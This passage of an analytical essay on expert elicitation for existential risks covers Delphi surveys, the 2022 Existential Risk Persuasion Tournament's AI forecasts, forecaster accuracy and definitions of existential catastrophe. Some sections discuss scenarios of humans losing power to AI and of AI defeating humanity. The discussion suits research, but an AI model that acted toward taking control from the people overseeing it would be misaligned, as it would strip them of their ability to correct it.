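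Convergence isn't guaranteed. The groups in one forecasting tournament on long-term risks hardly converged at all. Feedback on severity has a further limit, because a panelist who learns that most people would find life under machines bearable has learned about their values, which doesn't show that her own are wrong.

Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 quantified claims about existential hazards and concluded that researchers should use Delphi and related forms of structured questioning more widely. The recommendation is reasonable because these methods make judgment more orderly than alternatives such as one person's unexplained guess. However, the experiments on feedback give little direct evidence about the accuracy of forecasts over centuries.

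### Early answers and absent participants

A real-time Delphi has two additional problems. Early answers can influence later ones, and many participants may never come back.

An extreme case shows how much the first answers could matter. If the first panelist answers "crushing", the second answers "endurable", and each of the next 90 copies an earlier answer picked at random, the final number of "crushing" answers is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 91. The panel might end up almost unanimous in either direction, or evenly split, and the result would provide no information about the risk.

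Real panelists have opinions of their own, so the effect should be much weaker, but it still exists. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) report an experiment with about 100,000 comments on a news website. They gave randomly chosen comments a single positive vote at the start, and those comments ended up with ratings about 25% higher on average. By contrast, readers largely corrected fake negative votes.

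Readers of the website saw the existing score before they voted. Many real-time Delphi platforms show the group's answers only after a participant has given her own, which protects her first answer to each question. She can still move toward the group when she revises it. Some platforms flag an answer outside the middle half of the panel's answers and prompt the participant for a reason. This may bring out a valuable argument, but it also gives dissenters extra work, which they can avoid by moving closer to the median.

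In *Validating an innovative real-time Delphi approach*, Gnatzy, Warth and colleagues (2011) compared real-time surveys with surveys in rounds and found broadly similar results. This suggests that one format can reasonably replace the other, but it doesn't show that either produces accurate answers, because both could lead participants to conform in the same way.

In a real-time survey, participants who don't return leave answers they never reconsidered. In a survey with rounds, the organisers have to decide whether to keep the answers of people who drop out. If they discard them, the panel may appear to converge even though nobody has changed their mind. For example, if six of ten panelists rate a risk as crushing and two of the four dissenters leave, the majority grows from 60% to 75%.

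### What the two risk surveys disclose

Neither of the two main surveys reports how the answers changed between first and last.

The Joint Research Centre describes its real-time method as "facilitating consensus building", but it publishes only the final shares, so readers can't tell whether the panel's answers converged. This matters particularly for the loss of human power, which 50% of the panel rated as crushing. The panel had a lasting disagreement if that share was 50% from the start. If it rose from, say, 35% as people saw the comments, either good arguments or conformity produced the label "existential". The label depends on the most common answer, so even a slight drift towards the leading answer could have decided it.

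*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes the feedback in more detail but, again, does not compare the first and last ratings. According to its introduction, repeated rounds help to distinguish stable consensus from premature convergence, but making that distinction requires this comparison. The researchers have made their data public, so they or others could still publish the comparison if the files contain the ratings from each round.

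In the second and third rounds, the experts saw charts of the panel's ratings, anonymous comments, and AI-written summaries of those comments. Some clearly read the comments and argued with them. One expert objected that others underestimated how often users deliberately provoke toxic content. Another called it "a mere hand-waving argument" to say that bias comes from choices about data and training. These experts did not simply give way to the majority, but the researchers chose which comments to publish, so we can't tell from them how common such resistance was.

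The summaries gave the organisers and their software some influence over what the panel noticed. In the published example, on misalignment, the summary begins with experts who expect substantial to severe harm and mentions those who find the risk implausible only near the end. The summary appears above a list of 12 comments, although 125 experts had named misalignment as a subject they knew about, so the panelists saw many more ratings than written reasons.

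About a fifth of the experts dropped out before the end. That is a moderate loss for such a long questionnaire, but it could affect the results if the people who left held different views. For example, if the 214 who stayed gave a catastrophe a 20% chance on average and the 58 who left would have given it 10%, the average for the whole panel would be about 18%.

The questionnaire also showed experts their earlier answers already filled in. This saved them a lot of work, but it makes an unchanged rating hard to interpret. An expert may have read every comment and remained convinced, or she may have just clicked through to the end. A button marked "I have reconsidered this and keep my answer" would have distinguished these cases with little extra effort.

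### What a threshold measures

A consensus threshold measures only how close together the answers are, so a panel can meet it and still be wrong. Until the 1980s, most doctors thought that stress and stomach acid caused ulcers, and a Delphi survey of them would probably have met any reasonable threshold. Researchers then showed that a bacterium causes many ulcers.

A threshold can even mislead readers about agreement. In the AI expert survey, the researchers applied one to ratings, on scales from 1 to 5, of who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for it. At least 90% of the answers had to be within one step of the median. In the main text of *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, more than 60% also had to be exactly on the median, but in the supplement the figure is more than 50%. The chart notes include only the 90% rule, so it isn't clear which version the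 researchers used to determine consensus.

The difference affects one finding. The researchers report that 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings reached consensus but only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones, and conclude that experts agree most at the extremes. However, if the median is 5, the top of the scale, at least half of the answers must be 5, so the 50% condition is met almost automatically. If the median is 3, answers can fall on both sides of it. A panel in which 30% answer 2, 40% answer 3 and 30% answer 4 would fail, even though everybody is within one step of the median.

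The 90% rule has the opposite effect, since it allows three different answers around a median of 3 but only two around a median of 5. The experts may therefore really agree more about extreme cases, but readers would need the full distributions of answers to judge how much of the gap comes from the rule.

The researchers sensibly applied no threshold to the probabilities of harm and described the remaining disagreements as something that Delphi "exposes rather than resolves".

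### Better ways to use feedback

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) combines Delphi with discussion. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues (2018) explain the steps in *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol*.

Each expert first investigates the question and answers it alone. For a quantity, she gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and her confidence that the truth lies within the range. The group then sees everyone's answers without names and discusses the differences, while a facilitator encourages people to question the evidence and clarify what the words mean. Each expert then makes a second estimate in private, and the organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

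Hemming and a second team tested the protocol in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018). They randomly assigned 76 participants to eight groups and asked them to estimate 14 future events and measurements on the Great Barrier Reef. Compared with the actual results, the combined group answers were almost always more accurate than individual ones, and the discussion and second estimate brought further improvement. The discussion also removed ambiguities in the questions.

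That last benefit is the best reason to use the protocol for long-term risks, especially for entries as broad as "loss of power by humans". The results on accuracy apply less well to such risks, because the team could check the answers to the reef questions. Discussion also brings back some of the dangers of a meeting, since a persuasive speaker can sway the group even if the written answers are anonymous.

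An easier change is to show reasons before numbers. Panelists would read the strongest arguments for each answer, revise their own, and only then learn how many people chose each one. The evidence for this order is indirect. The experiments on false feedback show that numbers can move people's answers in the wrong direction, and Rowe and Wright's experiment suggests that changes made after reading reasons tend to be good ones. But the work of Bolger's team suggests that weak reasons may not help, so organisers would have to ask for specific evidence instead of leaving an optional comment box.

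Organisers can also report stable disagreement as a result in its own right. Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer proposed stopping a survey when the distribution of answers stops changing, whether or not the panel agrees. Their measure can be written as

change = ½ × (sum of the differences in the number of people at each step) ÷ number of panelists

They treated a change of less than 15% as stable. Suppose 40 panelists rate a risk. In the second round, 20 answer "crushing", 16 "endurable" and 4 "imperceptible", and in the third the numbers are 18, 19 and 3. The differences of 2, 3 and 1 add up to 6. Half of that is 3, or 7.5% of the panel, so the split is stable and another round would probably achieve little. But the most common answer has changed from "crushing" to "endurable", so a label based on it would have changed too.

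The measure misses individual changes that cancel out. If five panelists move from "endurable" to "crushing" and five move the other way, it shows no change, so organisers should also count how many panelists revised their answers. The AI survey's researchers considered a rule based on stability but decided readers would find it harder to understand than a threshold. A small table showing the first and last distributions and the number of people who moved would be easy enough to read.

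## Who sits on the panel and whether its ratings prove accurate

Feedback can only spread what somebody on the panel already knows, so the results of a survey depend heavily on who takes part. That depends on whom the organisers invite and which of those people choose to answer.

### Generalists, specialists and volunteers

Everyone in the European survey was asked about all 40 risks, but nobody is an expert on everything from price-fixing cartels to a loss of human power. A flood specialist's answer about cartels counted as much as an economist's. However, few members of such a panel have a professional stake in any one risk.

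In the AI expert Delphi, people rated only the risks they knew something about. This makes their answers better informed, but people who study a particular danger have often chosen it because they think it is serious. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists many of the panelists as co-authors and notes under competing interests that some may hold positions in organisations with a commercial or policy interest in AI. The researchers point out that they collected all answers anonymously and reported them only in aggregate. This limits what any one panelist can gain by exaggerating, but it doesn't correct a bias that most of the panel shares.

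Recruitment can skew a panel's average rating even when everybody answers honestly. In an invented example, 200 of the 1,000 researchers in a field think a catastrophe has a 20% chance and 800 think it has a 2% chance, so the field's average is 5.6%. The organisers invite all of them. Of the more worried researchers, 40% accept, but only 10% of the others do, because they would rather not spend hours on a danger they consider unlikely. The panel then has 80 people from each group and an average of 11%, about twice the field's. Organisers could check for this by asking everyone who declines for one quick rating.

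### Who is an expert on a loss of human power

Experts on a subject are not necessarily good at judging its extremes. Beard and colleagues describe how David Manheim asked infectious disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people. They tended to dispute that this could happen. Manheim then challenged them to give a fundamental reason why it was impossible and to think through what properties such a disease would need. By the end, only one expert still called it impossible, arguing that public health services would always stop it in time. The others reached reasonable agreement but didn't want Manheim to quote them because they feared for their reputations. Questioning like this may push experts too far, but their first answers were clearly not considered judgments either.

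Finding experts on a loss of human power is harder still, because the subject doesn't belong to any one profession. A machine-learning researcher may know whether AI systems could soon run a power grid better than people do, but she has no special knowledge of whether the grid's owners would let them, or whether a government could take the job back ten years later, after the engineers who used to do it have retired. Political scientists, historians and the engineers themselves probably know more about that. If the survey entry means legal rights for rivers, the right expert is an environmental lawyer.

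Organisers of future surveys could therefore put different parts of the question to different people. They could ask a random sample of the public how bad life would be under such conditions, since that is largely a matter of values.

### Experts against superforecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 shows how much the choice of panel can matter. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October with 169 participants. Roughly half were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate short-term forecasts.

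The tournament resembled a Delphi survey, except that people also worked in teams and could win money. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, describes four stages in which participants refined their forecasts and arguments together. They could win prizes for good written arguments. For forecasts about years after 2030, they also earned rewards for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, because the real outcomes would come too late to use.

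The two groups gave these median estimates for AI:

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a catastrophe from any cause a 20% chance by 2100 and extinction a 6% chance, while the median superforecaster gave them 9% and 1%. "Catastrophe" meant that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and "extinction" that fewer than 5,000 people remain. For AI alone, the experts' estimate for 2100 was nearly six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and nearly eight times for extinction.

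*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that forecasters in the tournament saw roughly a 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century, but that was the median of the 29 AI experts. The median of the 88 superforecasters was 0.38%, so quoting only one group is misleading.

Both questions counted only deaths, so neither measured a loss of human power. If machines took over every important decision but everyone lived on comfortably, that would not count as a catastrophe in the tournament. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a commentary on the results, suggests that some of the gap between the catastrophe and extinction forecasts may come from people who imagined AI defeating humans but letting them survive in some form. The forecasts can't confirm this, since a forecaster might instead have imagined AI helping terrorists build a biological weapon.

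The teams discussed how humans might lose power. Some argued that people would see the danger and never give AI control of critical systems. Others argued that people would hand over control because AI would be so much more efficient. The answer depends on how companies and governments behave under pressure, so knowing how AI works isn't enough to settle it.

### Who the tournament's experts were

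The experts weren't a random sample of their fields. The open call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, appeared on an online forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible and often treat existential risk as a priority. It invited anyone interested to answer questions about their views on existential risk. Two analysts then classified the applicants by their publications and work history.

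Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. They also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader argued that a specialist who gives up months of free time to debate the end of the world is probably unusually open to strange ideas, and that this openness may explain part of the gap between the groups.

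This is plausible, but nobody tested it, and it doesn't show that the experts were wrong. People may go to such meetups because they have studied the arguments and found them convincing. The experts' forecasts on nuclear war also don't fit the explanation well. Their median for extinction from nuclear war by 2100 was 0.55%. The philosopher Toby Ord, who is influential among effective altruists, had put the risk of any existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 0.1% over a century.

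A participant's general outlook seems to matter, because people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war too. Few people know much about all three, so if the forecasts reflected only knowledge of each subject, we would expect the estimates to be less correlated. An organiser who recruits more pessimists will probably raise the ratings for every risk on the list.

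Some participants doubted that the AI experts knew much about AI. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more worried about AI than most, felt he knew as much about its risks as the experts he met, and he noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise. However, he saw only a small fraction of the participants.

### Why nobody changed their mind

Hardly anyone changed their mind during four months of discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence as probability theory prescribes, but that it makes more sense if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when events are unlikely to prove them wrong. As support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but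 not for the near future. These believers also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

Participants suggested less interesting reasons, which may be just as important. McCluskey complained that the discussion covered 59 questions, and would have preferred to focus on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Another participant often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten his own reasoning by the time it came. He described his teammates as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". A Delphi survey also relies on anonymous written comments, so it could easily have the same problems.

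ChatGPT came out after the tournament, but when the Institute went back to a few of the forecasters in May 2023, most of them stuck to their forecasts.

Some of the disagreement was about timing. After the tournament, the Institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, exists by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Under the same assumption, the medians for extinction by 2200 were 3% and 7%. The experts' median thus fell from almost nine times the superforecasters' to little more than twice it. These questions used a looser definition of extinction, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many superforecasters expected the danger to come later and did not rule it out.

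The groups also agreed more about what to do than about the probabilities. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential disasters, both gave AI the largest share. Both also put AI first on every other question about resources except one, which asked how to divide a hypothetical $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on prevention. On that question, the superforecasters ended up putting nuclear risk first.

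### Which group was more accurate

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and clearly more accurate than educated members of the public. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. The public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

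Both groups underestimated progress in AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, they gave the following probabilities to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
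| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On average, the experts gave these outcomes a probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. The superforecasters came closer on green technology, however, so the experts' forecasts are not always the better guide to the future of technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

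The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in AI, hydrogen and carbon capture. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. These results could reflect general optimism about the speed of technology just as well as special insight into AI.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which then didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. This is a poor reason to rely on them for existential risks, because a rule that always predicts no change would be right every year before an extinction and still fail to predict it.

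The check offers some support for Delphi's practice of combining answers. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat the rule of assuming no change, but it did not beat the rule of extending the trend.

The Institute then found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of any of the long-term risks by 2100. Short-term accuracy therefore so far gives us no good reason to believe either the 3% or the 0.38%.

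### What one outcome says about a probability

An event to which someone gave a 2.3% chance can still happen without showing that she was wrong. Such events should occur about once in 43 cases. What an outcome can do is favour one forecaster over another, and there is a simple way to work out how much. If two people gave an event the probabilities *p* and *q*, the outcome favours the first over the second by a factor of

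p / q if the event happens, and (1 − p) / (1 − q) if it doesn't.

The experts gave the gold-medal performance an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%, so the result favours the experts by a factor of 3.7. A reader who had trusted both groups equally should now trust the experts somewhat more on such questions. The four AI results aren't separate pieces of evidence, because faster progress in AI than people expected could explain them all. Multiplying their factors, which gives about 65, would therefore greatly overstate the case for the experts.

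The calculation is much less helpful for extinction from AI. If humanity is still here in 2100, the outcome favours the superforecasters' 0.38% over the experts' 3% by a factor of only 0.9962 / 0.97, or 1.027. More than a hundred separate worlds would have to survive the century before the evidence favoured the lower estimate by 20 to one. Astral Codex Ten makes the same point without the arithmetic. If humanity does die out, the evidence favours the experts by a factor of nearly eight, but nobody will be alive to use it.

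Long periods without a disaster can also be misleading. In an example from Beard and colleagues, the probability that an asteroid of a certain size strikes the Earth is 0.004 per year. There is about a 67% chance that 100 years of records would show no strike, so most such records would lead people to underestimate the risk. They describe Gordon Woo's proposal to count near misses as well. A century without a strike is much less reassuring if several asteroids of that size passed close by. A similar approach to the loss of human power might count cases in which people struggled to take a decision back from an automated system.

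Very different estimates can persist when there are no outcomes to check them against. Hadshar's comparison of published figures for AI includes James Fodor's estimate of a 0.0005% chance of extinction by 2120 and Ord's estimate of a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe over about the same period. Ord's definition is broader, since it includes the destruction of humanity's potential, but this can hardly explain a factor of 20,000.

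Outcomes also don't correct mistakes that come from the wording of a question. In a survey of the public, estimates of the risk of extinction were about a million times lower when the question asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. An employee of the Institute thought that this would affect experts and superforecasters less, because they had firmer views or more practice with probabilities. He may be right, but even a much smaller effect could be larger than the gap between the two groups' estimates.

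### Weighting people by their record

Since nobody can score existential forecasts directly, researchers have looked for other ways to decide whose answers should count most.

In Roger Cooke's "classical" method, experts answer test questions whose answers the organisers know or can easily find out. When the organisers combine the experts' answers to the real questions, they give more weight to those who came closer to the truth on the test. In an invented example, one expert puts a risk at 2% and another at 10%. A plain average gives 6%. If the first expert did well enough on the test to receive three quarters of the weight, the combined estimate is 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10%, or 4%.

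According to Beard and colleagues, several studies have found that weighting participants by their accuracy predicts better than simple averaging. They doubt that this method suits existential risks, because there are no earlier cases to test people on. Organisers could use short-term questions about AI instead, but there is no obvious way to tell how accuracy on those relates to accuracy over a century. The tournament's follow-up has since strengthened this objection. If short-term accuracy has no relation to people's long-term estimates, weighting by it would probably change the combined estimate very little. It would also make the result look more precise than it is.

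Researchers identified superforecasters by their scores on earlier questions. The superforecasters' record covers mostly political and economic events in the near future. In the project that identified them, their accuracy fell significantly when they forecast more than 12 months ahead.

Other ways of weighting experts' answers also have problems. Organisers can ask experts to rate each other's reliability, but for existential risks those ratings mean little. They can also ask the same question twice and give more weight to experts who answer consistently, as a study of rising sea levels did two years apart. But an expert whose answer changed may have learned something in between rather than guessed both times.

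### Predicting other people's answers

The tournament's own solution was *reciprocal scoring*. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. They scored higher the closer these predictions were to the others' actual forecasts. A participant could disagree with everybody and still score well if she predicted their forecasts accurately.

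This lets organisers score people immediately, even on questions about 2100. There is some evidence that people who score well also make more accurate short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether their long-range forecasts are more accurate too.

In the tournament, people with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of the risks. Among superforecasters, the top fifth gave extinction from AI by 2100 a median probability of 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for the whole group. Among AI experts, the median was 0.24% for the top fifth, compared with 3% for the whole group. But the top fifth of the experts consisted of only five people, so their result is a weak reason to prefer the lower estimates.

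Hadshar also notes that the superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so some of them may already have known their friends' opinions.

The method may have a further bias. People often assume that others think as they do, and Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts. On a panel where most estimates are low, this mistake lowers the scores of worried participants but not of typical ones. This could explain the link between high scores and low estimates even if the worried participants were right about AI.

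### What expert judgment is good for

After reviewing ten ways of putting numbers on existential risks, Beard and colleagues concluded that none was best for every purpose. They rated each method informally on four criteria. These are their ratings for five of them:

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Usefulness for policy | Ease of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | low to medium | very low | low | high |
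| Survey with a simple average | medium | low | low | medium |
| Weighted average | low to medium | low | low | low |
| Delphi, IDEA and similar methods | medium to high | medium | medium | low |
| Adapting a large scientific model | high | high | high | very low |

The ratings are expert judgments, and nobody has tested them against results. But the general pattern, that better methods take more work, is convincing. Scientific models do best, and climate researchers and astronomers have them. Nobody has a comparable model of how humans might lose power, so expert judgment is the main option. Every source on the threat from AI that Beard's team reviewed relied at least partly on somebody's opinion.

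They also warn that combining a panel's median answers to separate questions can misrepresent its views. Suppose a panel estimates how likely superintelligent AI is, and how likely it would then be to cause extinction. One expert answers 90% and 10%, another 50% and 50%, and a third 10% and 90%. The median answer to each question is 50%, and multiplying the two medians gives a 25% chance of extinction. But multiplying each expert's own answers gives 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%. Organisers who want to know what a panel thinks about the final outcome should ask about it directly.

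Beard's team found that researchers often kept citing poor estimates when better ones existed, and that few people who offered an opinion said how uncertain they were. A few hours of training can teach most people to judge their own uncertainty reliably, so this would be easy to improve. The team recommends following the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which uses one set of words for how likely something is and another for how confident its authors are in that judgment. A climate scientist and a panelist guessing about machines in 2100 might both say 10%, and readers need to know that the climate scientist's figure rests on far more evidence.

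## Which large-scale risks count as existential

Panelists who agreed about the future would still disagree about which risks are existential if they defined the word differently. Official definitions also differ. In a 2022 law, the United States Congress defined existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, while the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction also includes "the irreversible end of development". *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) compares the two definitions. RAND produced the report for the US Department of Homeland Security because the 2022 law required an assessment of such risks.

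Researchers mostly apply one of three tests: whether humanity dies out, loses its long-term potential, or loses most of the expected value of its future.

### Human extinction

For the extinction test, Greaves counts only a premature extinction as a catastrophe, because humanity will die out eventually, if only when the universe runs out of usable energy. She also adds the word "sentient", meaning able to feel, to Bostrom's phrase about intelligent life from Earth. Without it, the replacement of humanity by intelligent machines that feel nothing would count as survival.

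The test leaves out disasters that many people would consider about as bad as extinction. Greaves gives three examples. A nuclear war or pandemic might leave a small population that lives at subsistence level and never rebuilds an advanced civilisation. A totalitarian regime might use technology to control the whole world permanently. Extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support.

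The main attraction of the extinction test is that people can count survivors without agreeing on what makes a future good. But treating extinction as the worst possible outcome depends on a view about that. Someone who thinks that people who are never born lose nothing, or that preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness, may not consider extinction the worst outcome. That person could still consider permanent totalitarian rule one of the gravest catastrophes and worry about it most, but the extinction test would exclude it.

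### Humanity's potential

Bostrom's definition covers destroyed potential as well as extinction, so it includes all three of Greaves's examples if the damage is large enough. Ord shortens the definition to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and drops the separate mention of extinction, since an extinct species has no potential left.

"Potential" is hard to define. It could mean the best future that is still possible, but then almost nothing destroys it. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship that will very probably last until humanity dies out, but has about a 1% chance of being overthrown. Because the regime might fall, the best possible future is as good as it was before the takeover. Most people would still want to call the takeover an existential catastrophe.

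Defining potential as how well things would go if humanity acted as wisely as it could doesn't help either, because many of the scenarios people worry about are catastrophes because nobody expects humanity to act wisely in them. Greaves concludes that the idea of potential is useful only if it accounts for how likely each future is, which leads to the last test.

### Expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed in 2015 that an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Expected value is the average value of all possible futures, with the likelier ones counting for more. Greaves measures the loss against the loss from extinction. In her version, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

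expected value now − expected value if C happened > α × (expected value now − expected value if humanity died out at once)

Here α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% but considers 50% reasonable too.

Suppose the future has an expected value of 100 points today, and would be worth nothing if humanity died out. After the dictator's takeover, there is a 1% chance of a future worth 100 and a 99% chance of one worth 5. The expected value is then about 6, so the takeover destroys about 94% of it and is existential whether the threshold is 50% or 90%. Suppose instead that climate change permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support by 70%, but leaves them as well off as before. If value depends on total well-being, the loss is 70 points, which is existential at the 50% threshold but not at 90%. If value depends on average well-being, nothing is lost.

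The phrase "if C happened" also leaves unclear whether to count only what an event causes or also what it reveals. Greaves prefers to count only what it causes. She describes a dictatorship that is already permanent, although only its inner circle knows. When everyone else finds out, their expectations for the future fall sharply, but the discovery doesn't make the future any worse. The same distinction matters for environmental risks, because the collapse of a fishery may be a disaster in itself or a sign that an ecosystem was beyond saving years earlier.

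Here is how the tests classify some invented outcomes:

| Outcome | Extinction | Destroyed potential | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| An asteroid kills everyone | existential | existential | existential |
| Survivors of a war never rebuild | not existential | existential | existential |
| A dictatorship has a 1% chance of falling | not existential | depends on the meaning of "potential" | existential |
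| Progress stops, but people live comfortably | not existential | existential for Bostrom | depends on how much better the future would have been |
| Civilisation collapses and recovers after 1,000 years | not existential | not existential | probably not existential |

An existential catastrophe can begin without mass death. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* points out that a lasting dystopia could arise with little or no bloodshed, whereas a collapse without recovery would probably kill many people. Some definitions of global catastrophe require a minimum level of harm, such as 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in economic damage. Under such a definition, a catastrophe could be existential without being globally catastrophic.

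### Whose idea of a good future

The tests that go beyond extinction require a view about which futures are worth having. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that these tests rely on a view few people share, which they call the "techno-utopian approach". On this view, advanced technology could create a future of enormous value, partly by turning humans into longer-lived and happier beings, and failing to reach that future would be an existential catastrophe.

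Their best example is a society that lives sustainably and fairly for the next billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's definition puts this outcome in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. CAPAS, a centre at Heidelberg University that studies ideas of apocalypse, similarly concludes that under his earlier definition, any political movement that held back the advance of intelligence would count as an existential risk.

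Cremer and Kemp also think the order of Ord's plan is wrong. Ord wants humanity to make itself safe from existential risks first and then take its time to reflect on what its potential is. But people can't tell whether their potential is safe until they have decided what it is. The definitions also don't specify how much potential must be lost, or how certain it must be that the loss is permanent, so two careful researchers could classify the same risk differently.

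One reply is that people can agree some outcomes are terrible without agreeing on the best one. Cremer and Kemp themselves concede that hardly anybody would want to live through a nuclear winter, and that an asteroid strike would rule out many futures that people might want. They also accept that a view can be unpopular and correct. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, but concern about extinction doesn't depend on consequentialism. Greaves mentions philosophers who share this concern without starting from well-being.

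Another reply is that the expected-value test doesn't prescribe any particular values. A reader who cares most about equality can judge each future by how equal it is. Cremer and Kemp answer that researchers then apply their own values without saying so, and that the commitments in Bostrom's definition are at least explicit. This is a fair warning about how people use the test, but the remedy is for researchers to state their values when they use it.

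The objection is strong against counting comfortable stagnation as existential but weak against counting permanent misery. Cremer and Kemp recommend studying the causes of catastrophe and extinction separately from the ethics of what would be lost. Greaves suggests something similar, keeping value in the definition but letting scientists analyse particular events, such as a permanent takeover, in more neutral terms. The two proposals would lead to much the same research.

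### Could environmental damage be existential?

Of the two environmental risks that the European study called existential, degradation has much stronger support in the panel's answers than disasters.

Neither risk easily qualifies as an extinction risk, because environmental damage would have to kill people everywhere, including in the places least affected. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh mention that the human population may have fallen to between 3,000 and 10,000 people around 70,000 years ago, possibly after a huge volcanic eruption. Both the number and the cause are disputed, but if the estimate is right, our ancestors recovered from a far smaller population than most environmental scenarios would leave.

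The case for calling environmental damage existential therefore rests mostly on the risk of collapse. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Kemp and colleagues argue that researchers have neglected the worst outcomes of climate change. They say warming could set off other disasters such as wars, put many systems under stress at once, and leave humanity less able to recover from a later catastrophe. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh describe related work by Liu, Lauta and Maas on "boring apocalypses", in which civilisation declines slowly through many connected failures rather than a single event. They also cite Kareiva and Carranza, who think the greatest environmental danger is how little anyone knows about how ecosystems collapse when several stresses reinforce each other.

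Past mass extinctions offer some support. According to research that Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite, asteroid strikes and massive volcanic activity caused mass extinctions only when communities of species had already lost much of their resilience. Warming of more than 6°C would also bring temperatures far outside anything *Homo sapiens* has experienced, which makes our survival to date less reassuring.

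Ord is much less worried about climate change as a direct cause of existential catastrophe. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance that it leads to one within a century at about one in 1,000, the same as his estimate for nuclear war. Willis and colleagues think warming of 2°C is likely and would be catastrophic for some localities and regions, but not for the world. They estimate the chance of more than 4°C at less than 1%, but think it could have catastrophic results. AEI's *Global Existential Risks*, a commentary from an American think tank, emphasises that Willis and colleagues do not identify climate change as existential, and interprets the risks they describe as local and regional.

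That reading is fair for moderate warming, but it leaves out what the RAND researchers write about warming above 4°C. Their assessment also covers only the next 30 years, as Congress required. Thirty years is long enough to learn something about the chance of a nuclear war, but much of the damage from today's emissions will come later. A low rating for that period is therefore weak evidence against the view of the European panel, which considered all future generations.

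Of the two environmental entries, degradation has the stronger case for being existential. It could be permanent, since extinct species don't return and soil can take thousands of years to form. It is less clear how it could permanently ruin everyone's life, because people may find substitutes for much of what they lose. The panel may therefore have had different harms in mind for its two answers, lost species for "pan-generational" and famine for "crushing". Disasters have a weaker case unless they trigger permanent harm, because floods and wildfires end and people rebuild.

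Severe environmental damage could be existential if it permanently reduced what the Earth can support, or if it caused a collapse from which nobody recovered. Nobody has shown that either is likely, and much of the harm called "degradation" is far less severe.

### Why the panel put war lower

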